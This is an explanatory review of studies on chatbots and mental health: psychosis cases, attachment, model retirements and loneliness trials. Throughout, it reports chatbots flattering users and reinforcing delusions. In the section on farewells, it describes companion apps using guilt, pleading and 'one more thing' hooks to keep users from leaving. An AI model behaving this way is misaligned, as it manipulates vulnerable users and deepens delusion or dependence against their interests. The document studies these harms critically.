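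If the free version hypothetically answered 3% of ordinary messages badly, the odds of a bad reply would be 3/97, or about 0.03. Multiplying those odds by 26 gives about 0.8, which is a probability of 45%. A bad reply would then be 15 times as likely, not 26 times. The corresponding odds ratio for GPT-5 was about 8.5 (95% confidence interval 3 to 24), so GPT-5 was better than the free version but far from reliable. The difference matters because people at risk of psychosis may more often be poor, as JAMA Network notes in its release on the study, and so less likely to pay for the better model.

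Chatbots also handle single messages more easily than weeks of conversation, and obvious delusions more easily than hinted ones. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, Yeung and colleagues simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts and found that chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions expressed only indirectly.

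Another team ran 116-turn conversations about the belief that reality is a computer simulation, and checked the replies at the start, after 50 turns and at the end. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini carried the highest risk. Bergson and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that GPT-5.2 was more likely to challenge delusional premises. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated 30 days of emerging psychosis. The 15 models tested followed four different courses, each harmful in a different way, so a good reply on the first day is not enough to show that a model is safe.

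These results are consistent with Transluce's finding that newer models respond better to obvious crises. They also mean that some of the clinical evidence is about products that have since changed. Most of the messages that Moore and colleagues could trace to a model involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired.

### Does the chatbot or the illness come first?

Karthik Sarma, who helped write up Ms. A's case, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. One of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. A chatbot may also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as some drugs can. Or it may make predisposed people fall ill sooner or more severely. If they then return to the chatbot because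 they are ill, the illness and the chatbot use make each other worse.

This last account, the feedback loop, fits the cases best. The 19-year-old's illness preceded his evenings with the chatbot, Ms. A had several risk factors, and the Vanderbilt raters judged the chatbot an amplifier far more often than a catalyst. But calling a chatbot an amplifier is a judgment about cause, and the raters based it on notes by clinicians who could not know how the patient would have fared without the chatbot.

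Mehta and colleagues compared two statistical models of chat logs that Moore's group had also studied. In one model, the user and the chatbot influence each other. In the other, the chatbot echoes the user's delusions but has no effect on what the user writes next. The first model fitted the logs much better, which is evidence that the influence is mutual. A user's delusional messages had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on the user, with coefficients of 5.68 and 1.25, but the user's effect faded faster. After about two more turns, the chatbot's influence on the user was greater.

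Statisticians call this kind of evidence Granger causality, meaning that one side's earlier messages help predict the other's later ones, even after allowing for the other's own history. This doesn't prove that one side influences the other. If someone stops sleeping halfway through a conversation, their messages may become more delusional after the chatbot's do, without the chatbot being responsible. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

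Researchers could get better evidence without making anyone ill by comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records, as Sarma and colleagues in San Francisco plan to do with Stanford researchers. Dated records of sleep, medication and first symptoms could show whether heavy chatbot use began before or after a person started to become unwell. But psychosis often develops over months before anyone notices, so even good records may leave the order uncertain. Researchers would also need to follow people at equal risk who don't use chatbots much.

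Changes of model could serve as natural experiments. When OpenAI moved users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, it changed their chatbot without changing their illnesses. If GPT-4o's flattery was sustaining delusions, people who were already deluded should have sent fewer delusional messages after the switch. If their illness alone was responsible, the rate should have stayed about the same. OpenAI could check this in its chat logs, although it would have to account for users who left.

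Researchers could also randomly assign consenting patients with psychosis to usual care, or to usual care plus help in cutting down on chatbots. If the patients who cut down recovered faster, the chatbot was doing some of the damage; otherwise, heavy use was more likely a symptom. Such a trial could show whether chatbots worsen an existing illness, but not whether they start one in healthy people. For that, researchers could track whether new cases of psychosis rise across a country as more people use chatbots. Torous has not seen a wave of cases, which counts against a large rise, but a small one would not be noticeable from a single clinic.

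In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard argues that enough is already known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The warning is sensible, since a chatbot can worsen an illness it didn't cause. But the 32 Danish patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively are a reason not to extend the warning too far to people with milder problems.

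### Trials of therapy chatbots

Some chatbots built for treatment have helped people in randomised trials. The best-known trial of one that runs on a language model, published in 2025, tested Therabot, which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues developed at Dartmouth College. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about six points in the Therabot group and by less than three in the waiting-list group. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with Therabot.

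This is good evidence that such a chatbot can be better than nothing over a short period. A comparison with a waiting list can't show whether Therabot was better than a self-help book, or how much of the benefit came from expecting to improve.

The Therabot trial is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot on conversations they had written based on established therapy methods, and staff monitored its messages so they could step in if a participant was in danger or a reply was inappropriate. General assistants learn partly from what users like, and nobody is there to step in when a conversation goes wrong. The trial also did not set out to treat people with psychosis or mania, and encouragement to act on one's ideas, which can help someone who is depressed, can harm someone who is becoming manic.

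Evidence from older programs carries over even less. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* explains that the original chatbots followed a decision tree and predefined rules. Their designers could check every possible reply in advance. Such a program may be dull or unhelpful, but it can't generate new replies that build on a user's delusion, as GPT-4o did with Ms. A's.

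## How people become attached to chatbots

Over many conversations, a chatbot that can respond to anything a user types can come to feel like someone who knows them. Attachment is a bond with someone or something that a person turns to for comfort and misses when it is gone. Psychologists first described it in infants and their carers, and later extended the idea to adult relationships, pets and objects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists four signs of attachment: staying close, distress at separation, seeking comfort when upset, and feeling secure enough to go out and try things. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four, though he calls the evidence for the last one tentative.

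### From an email draft to a confidant

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) write that many people who confide in a chatbot were not looking for a confidant. They compare the process to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate for a while before one mentions something personal.

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to soften an angry email to a colleague and mentions that he has been undermining her for months. She has disclosed something personal without deciding to. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, and she feels understood, which makes it easier to say more. If the product stores details from past conversations, she doesn't have to explain the colleague again next week. It answers at one in the morning, when her friends are asleep. She also doesn't risk gossip or have to listen to anyone else's troubles in return. After a few weeks,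 she opens the chatbot whenever she is upset, before she thinks of calling anyone.

Shi and colleagues use the term "path dependence" for the way each good experience with a chatbot makes another conversation with it more likely and a conversation with a friend less likely. Their main evidence is a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the first fell by 5.4% and the second rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics.

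The middle group is the most relevant to everyday use, because nobody told them to bring up their feelings. But the study measured what people said they would prefer, so it can't show that they confided in their friends any less. It also doesn't show how often practical use turns into emotional use. To measure that, researchers would have to follow new users from the first time they ask a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet or email.

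### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

The most informative experiment on attachment varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, modified Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. As such a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained another list of numbers, the steering vector *v*, on pairs of replies in which one sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They then added a multiple of it inside the model:

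new activations = original activations + λ × *v*

A positive λ made the chatbot warmer and more likely to joke, simulate emotions and talk about itself, while a negative λ made it colder and more formal. Adjusting λ gave the researchers finer control than written instructions would have, and users couldn't undo the setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

The researchers assigned each of the 2,028 British adults in the AI Security Institute's survey to one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters or government policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

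At first, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the relationship-seeking chatbots scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood than users of the relationship-avoiding ones, and about 6 points higher on sadness when the week's conversations ended. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

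Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at stopping grew while their enjoyment fell. To express the effect of the warmer chatbots, they used a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

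The result was 23, which corresponds to a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. It was 11, or about 9 points, when people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one.

These numbers are weaker evidence of clinical dependency than they seem. Participants fitted the dependency profile because of trends in their ratings, and they may not have lost sleep or neglected friends. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot for good, so it may not reflect a craving that grew all month.

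After a month, relationship-seeking chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04) compared with relationship-avoiding ones. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did about as well as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, which suggests that they missed out on a benefit more than they were harmed. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to these two groups.

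The trial also tests some of the steps in the email example. Personal topics raised reliance by almost 9 points and willingness to disclose by almost 7. Participants clearly noticed when a chatbot had memory, but this had mostly no effect on attachment. Warm chatbots without memory even seemed to remember more than cold ones did, so feeling known may depend more on manner than on stored facts. The trial can't show the effect of constant availability, because everyone had the same short daily sessions.

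Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, λ = 0.5, and the warmest chatbot put some people off. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so avoiding the most effusive personalities may not be enough to prevent attachment. As in the Oxford experiment, warmth came with flattery. When λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than in the trial, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the chatbot's agreement with users rather than its warmth.

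At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once, which implies that roughly 28% of the latter group did too. A good deal of this behaviour is therefore ordinary politeness.

### Farewells that keep people talking

Companion apps can exploit that politeness. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving.

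Five of the apps used such tactics. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average of these five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used them, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

It is less clear whether the companies intended their chatbots to discourage users from leaving. They earn more when people stay longer, and a companion can let users leave, as Flourish does. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such platforms. Some of the chatbots' behavior may come from characters written to be possessive.

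The team tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
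|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hints that there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pleads not to be left | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The paper claims that manipulation increases engagement "by up to 14×", but this figure is for the number of messages. Time increased about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed only to be polite, and one told the chatbot, Jessie, to take care of herself.

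This is good evidence that a chatbot can delay someone's departure, but weak evidence about attachment. Participants had only just met Jessie, and in a follow-up experiment the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Curiosity explained the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, but enjoyment and guilt explained neither. A chatbot can use the tactic only when people announce that they are leaving. In three other datasets, people did so in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

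The hint is the most worrying of the tactics because people don't seem to mind it. In a final experiment, participants who read the reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm were much more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral reply. The hint had no such effect, so a company could use it with little damage to its reputation.

Guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. De Freitas suggests that a chatbot that seems hurt or lonely appeals to the user's wish to care for others as well as their wish for comfort. A user who leaves then loses a source of support and also abandons someone who seems to need them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) raises a similar concern about protectiveness, and adds that these relationships have no natural end. A friendship may lapse when someone moves away, but a chatbot remains available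 on the user's phone. Both papers offer these ideas as hypotheses, and guilt had no effect on Jessie's users, which is slight evidence against De Freitas's.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes end these relationships, and users' reactions are some of the best evidence that they were attached. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, the company removed erotic roleplay from Replika worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users began replying "let's change the subject".

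De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Before the update, users wrote about 23 or 24 positive posts a day and a similar number of negative ones. Afterwards, they wrote 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen slightly at the same time of year in 2022. In March, Luka let existing users restore their old companions.

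Users may have posted angrily only because they had lost a feature they had paid for. To distinguish grief from disappointment, the team asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as to lose their Replika, but they expected to mourn the Replika more than any other technology. They rated that mourning at 64 out of 100, and only the loss of a pet scored higher, at 75. In another survey, 101 users said they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. The team recruited both groups through online Replika communities, so they were probably some of the app's most devoted users.

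People can also become attached to a general assistant. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users described the change as losing a trusted partner or companion (*The GPT-4o Shock*, 2025). OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, but in early 2026 it announced that developers would lose access in February. Users again protested under the slogan #keep4o, calling the newer models "cold" and "soulless" (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026, recounts both episodes).

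Grief was only part of that protest. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found from users' posts that some people had built their work around GPT-4o and others saw it as a unique companion. Taking away the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a campaign. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified more than 57,000 posts by theme, with about 10% on user rights and the governance of AI and another 11% on petitions and other collective action. De Freitas also reports that Replika's change provoked stronger signs of loss than the move to GPT-5. ChatGPT users, he found, felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people they were asked about, even strangers.

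A much broader analysis, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026), covers 30 cases in which a company changed, restricted or closed a chatbot that people used for company. For 19 of them, the researchers could compare Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with those from the two weeks after it. They used software to classify about seven million posts and comments, and allowed for trends in three unrelated forums, including one about films.

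After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. These changes are small. If 2% of posts had expressed anxiety before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5%, but the 95% interval includes zero, so this result is less certain. Suicidal and lonely language increased more when a change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as the model itself. Lonely language also increased more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases.

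The study shows that forums became more distressed, but not that their members became ill. Upset users may have posted more while contented ones stayed quiet. The researchers also mostly chose events that had already drawn complaints, so their average probably overstates the effect of a typical update. Still, the differences between cases suggest that companies can reduce the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes planning the end of a companion in advance so that the user leaves with skills for other relationships, which no platform had yet done.

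### Is it addiction?

People can grieve for a chatbot without being addicted to it, just as they can grieve for a pet. Addiction usually means losing control over an activity and continuing it despite serious harm. Questionnaires on problematic technology use also cover preoccupation, distress when the technology is unavailable, and a need to use it more and more.

In the longest study of the question, people's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use a year later. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 American adults from a five-week experiment in 2024. One group had used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk through stress and personal struggles, while the other had carried on as usual. The chatbot group became more attached during the experiment but did not report becoming more dependent. A year later, the two groups showed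 no detectable differences.

Problematic use was also rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who had reported stronger practical or social motives for using AI in 2024 tended to score higher. Using AI to manage feelings and difficulties accounted for about 60% of this link, and frequency of use for 18%. Suh and colleagues conclude that companies should monitor whether people shift towards emotional use, rather than how many hours they spend.

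That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers measured problematic use only once, at the end, so they can't tell whether it had grown. They measured emotional use at the same time, with a questionnaire that overlaps with the one for problematic use. One covers using AI "to manage my feelings", and the other covers turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so part of any strong correlation between them comes from the overlap. The team had also dropped two questions from the original scale because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. Those questions, on distress when ChatGPT is unavailable and on failed attempts to cut down, are among the closest to what people mean by addiction.

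For most users, then, "addiction" is the wrong word. Suh and colleagues cite a critique by Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, who argue that researchers shouldn't treat heavy ChatGPT use as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and harm to daily life. Kirk and colleagues likewise think displacement may describe their results better than addiction. Their trial had no comparison group that spent the same amount of time on a phone game, so it can't show that chatbots are more habit-forming than other apps. "Emotional dependence" is a more useful term because it doesn't imply a diagnosis, though the problem it describes can be serious. A few people may still meet the stricter definition of addiction, and a survey of 114 mostly low-risk adults could easily miss them.

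### When attachment does no harm

Some attachment to a chatbot may help people, and some is harmless, as when a widower tells a chatbot about his day and still goes to his bowls club. In Kirk's trial, the largest group of participants, 45%, came to like their chatbot more and to miss it more over the month, which is how people usually respond to something they enjoy.

A chatbot would most clearly benefit someone if it gave them the confidence to deal with other people. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. He also cites the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, in which 18% of teenagers said they used companions to practise social interaction. The survey doesn't show that the practice helped them. The student study compared using the app with using no app, so any structured activity might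 have produced some of the gain.

How strongly a user feels about a chatbot is a poor guide to whether the attachment is harmful. It is more useful to ask whether the user can skip a day without distress, still tells friends about important things, and could cope if the company changed the model next month.

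## Whether chatbot company relieves or deepens loneliness

Loneliness is an unpleasant gap between the company people want and the company they feel they have, so a widow with three visitors a week may still be lonely. A chatbot could narrow the gap by making a person feel heard, or widen it by taking up evenings they would otherwise spend with friends. More than a billion people worldwide report being lonely, according to Gallup figures in Fortune (2026), so even a small average effect would affect many people.

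Four research teams have tested this in randomised experiments. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured relief from loneliness after a single conversation and over a week. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, gave people a companion chatbot for three weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran the 28-day trial with OpenAI. Shi's team took its figures on whom people prefer to confide in from that trial. Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia (UBC) and four colleagues compared a chatbot with a human stranger.

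| Experiment | People | Length | Comparison | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | About 1,100 online participants | 7 days | No chatbot | 14 points lower out of 100, day to day |
| Li and colleagues | 296 first-year students | 14 days | A fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | Down 2% with the chatbot, 2% with the journal, 9% with the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Word games | No overall effect |
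| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Other ways of using the chatbot | No significant differences |

### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas and his co-authors began studying whether AI companions reduce loneliness after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that lonely people used the app and felt better for it. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. Another group talked to the chatbot believing it was human. The companion relieved loneliness about as much as a person did, and more than the videos. People also underestimated how much it would help them.

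Participants in the week-long experiment, which De Freitas describes in To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*, rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day. Ratings fell by an average of 16 points among those who talked to the companion. The others had neither a chatbot nor a substitute for one, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of the companion from that of any pleasant daily activity.

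In further experiments, the team compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simple chatbot that could do only a few tasks. Conversational skill helped explain the relief, but feeling heard explained more of it. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Asking people how lonely they are before a chat might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards, so in the last experiment the researchers asked only afterwards and still found a benefit.

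This is convincing evidence that a good chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while, but how long the relief lasts is less clear. The 2024 draft stated that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026), refers instead to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". These claims are quite different. If a man's loneliness is 50 every evening, drops to 35 when he talks to his companion, and is back at 50 by the next evening, he gets relief every day but is as lonely at the end of the week as he was at the start.

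### A chatbot against a stranger

Li's team therefore measured loneliness after two weeks as well as mood during them. They recruited first-semester students because starting university often makes people lonely. One group texted Sam, a GPT-4o mini chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and show care. A second group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, everyone completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

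The percentages in the table come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. For a student who began at 44 on the 20-to-80 scale, a 9% fall would be about four points and a 2% fall about one. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but these small improvements in mood didn't make them less lonely.

Sam failed even though the researchers found more empathy in its messages than in those of the human partners, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. But students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. Another possible explanation, a more mundane one, is that a fellow student can invite you to a study group. The trial can't separate these explanations,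 because a human partner offers both someone to support and the chance of an invitation.

Some details of the design favoured the humans. The student pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Sam was instructed not to press students to confide in it, and Fisher points out in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that commercial companions may do much more to create a bond. Afterwards, 33% of students kept in touch with their human partner and 14% kept talking to Sam. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are.

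### Three weeks of word games, four weeks of ChatGPT

Guingrich and Graziano compared people using a companion chatbot with a control group that played word games every day. This is a stricter test than comparing them with people who do nothing, because word games are also a small, regular diversion on a screen. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to De Freitas.

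The average may hide differences between participants. Those with a stronger wish for social contact saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people. The word-game group showed no such pattern. But Guingrich and Graziano didn't assign people to see a chatbot as humanlike, so this part of their result is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment.

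Trials of this size can also miss small effects. If two groups have *n* people each, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of about

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

With about 91 people in each group, as in the word-game trial, this comes to 0.41, and for Li's comparison of Sam with the journal it is about 0.40. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start makes a trial more sensitive, but both teams could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 in either direction. They can be fairly confident only that the average effect was not large.

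In a larger study, Fang and colleagues assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, for nine combinations in all. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can show whether one kind of use is better than another, but not whether any of them is better than not using a chatbot.

Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. With about 327 people per mode, the formula gives a detectable difference of 0.22, so this null result is more informative than those of the smaller trials. The abstract on MIT's website reports no significant effects of the conditions, contrary to the impression left by early coverage. 404 Media quoted the paper as saying that some uses "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness".

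### The trouble with heavy users

In the best-known result of the four-week trial, participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This doesn't establish that heavy use made them lonelier, because Fang's team randomised the version of the chatbot and left the amount of use largely to the participants. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot for an hour a night and finished the trial lonelier, as they would have without the chatbot.

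The companion study, *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated tools to analyse more than four million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. It also found that very heavy use went with more signs of dependence. The larger sample makes the correlation more precise, but it doesn't show whether heavy use causes dependence.

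Chatbot use is not always linked to loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and could account for about half of the variation in their loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

People who take up companion chatbots already differ from other people when they start. In a survey of students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, a far higher rate than among comparable students, according to De Freitas. Researchers at Aalto University compared Replika users' posts on Reddit with those of other groups. The Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In 18 interviews, companion users often said they had turned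 to a chatbot during a lonely period, a bereavement or a breakup. The university presents the work as causal, but that claim depends on how well the comparison groups match the Replika users, because the posts of someone who has just been bereaved are likely to become gloomier with or without Replika.

### Four surveys in a year

Following people over time at least shows whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 26% to 30% at each survey had used a chatbot for social purposes. Those purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so the group is much broader than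 people with an AI friend.

Participants who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. Those whose use increased tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He thought the pattern suggested a feedback loop but warned against calling it a spiral, since something else in people's lives could be causing both the isolation and the chatbot use.

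The result depends on the measure of loneliness. The study measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. Elizabeth Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go, while people's sense of how connected they are is a stable part of their self-image that a chatbot would be unlikely to change much in four months.

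She may be right, but chance alone could also produce one positive result out of two, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. They accounted for life events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. A slow slide into depression isn't that kind of event, and it could lead someone to talk to a chatbot in March and feel cut off from everyone by July. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer, because it appeared with both measures.

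### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest gap between surveys, about a year. The researchers surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, then reached 439 of them again. Each time, they asked how much a person used chatbots, whether it was for companionship and how freely the person confided in them. Six more questions covered wellbeing, including life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging.

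Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once the researchers allowed for the person's earlier wellbeing and current use. But people who were using chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower wellbeing at that time. To explain this, Zhang's team tested whether chatbot use was replacing time with other people. Robert Kraut, one of the co-authors, had raised a similar question about the internet in 1998, when he asked whether it was making people less sociable.

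The test follows a path with two steps. The first step is the link between chatbot use and time spent with people face to face, and the second is the link between that time and wellbeing. Multiplying them gives the part of the association that passes through in-person contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.0238, or about −0.02 standard deviations

A user whose intensity of use is one standard deviation above average would be expected to spend 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. A full standard deviation less contact would go with wellbeing that is 0.14 lower, so the expected difference for this user is about a sixth of that, or roughly 0.02.

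The answers to the six questions imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points on the seven-point wellbeing scale, so the path through lost contact amounts to about 0.03 of a point. It is small because both links are weak. Work, family, health and distance from friends all affect how much people see each other, and wellbeing depends on far more than time spent with others.

In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, lower in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the link between heavier use and lower wellbeing, although they write that it "mainly explained" the link. The total link between intensity of use and wellbeing was about −0.08, and −0.06 remained after they allowed for in-person contact. They presumably set this remainder aside because it was less certain and not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't mean it was zero.

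A more basic difficulty is that chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing all come from the second survey, and the formula would work just as well if cause and effect were reversed. Someone who becomes depressed in the eighth month may stop seeing friends, stay in and talk to characters on Character.AI. Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier doesn't help, because this person was well then. The first survey also didn't ask about in-person contact, so it's unclear whether heavy users see less of other people than they used to, as displacement implies, or never saw much of them.

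The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the surveys. The link between use and wellbeing stayed in the same direction but weakened as the simulated figures moved closer to the first survey. This would be equally expected if chatbots had a harmful effect that wore off quickly or if a recent misfortune had affected both use and wellbeing.

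The study also lost 743 participants, most of whom had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. But heavier users and people with higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to answer again. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction for these losses, but it can't account for differences they didn't measure.

### Do chatbots replace time with people?

Experiments offer a cleaner test of whether chatbots displace human contact, and so far they have not found that effect. In Fang's trial, contact with real people did not differ significantly between conditions. Time with others also did not change in the three-week trial of flattering chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on relationships, and a month with a warmer chatbot left social health unchanged in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

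These results are reassuring about light use, but there was little chance of any other result, because five or ten minutes a day is too little to displace a friendship. Even Zhang's Character.AI users gave answers at the second survey that averaged close to the option for 10 to 30 minutes a day. If chatbots do serious harm by displacing friendships, it is probably among the few people who talk to them for several hours a day, and no researcher has yet assigned participants to use them that much.

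Chatbots might also lead people to confide less in each other without spending less time together. A woman who tells ChatGPT about her marriage can still have lunch with her sister every Sunday, but talk about the garden instead. In Fang's trial, people assigned to discuss personal topics with a chatbot became less inclined to discuss them with a human, though their contact with others didn't measurably change. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* links loneliness to young people's belief that a chatbot had replaced offline contact, rather than to chatbot use itself. But lonely people may be more likely to blame a chatbot for their lack of contact, and the survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether the loneliness or the belief came first.

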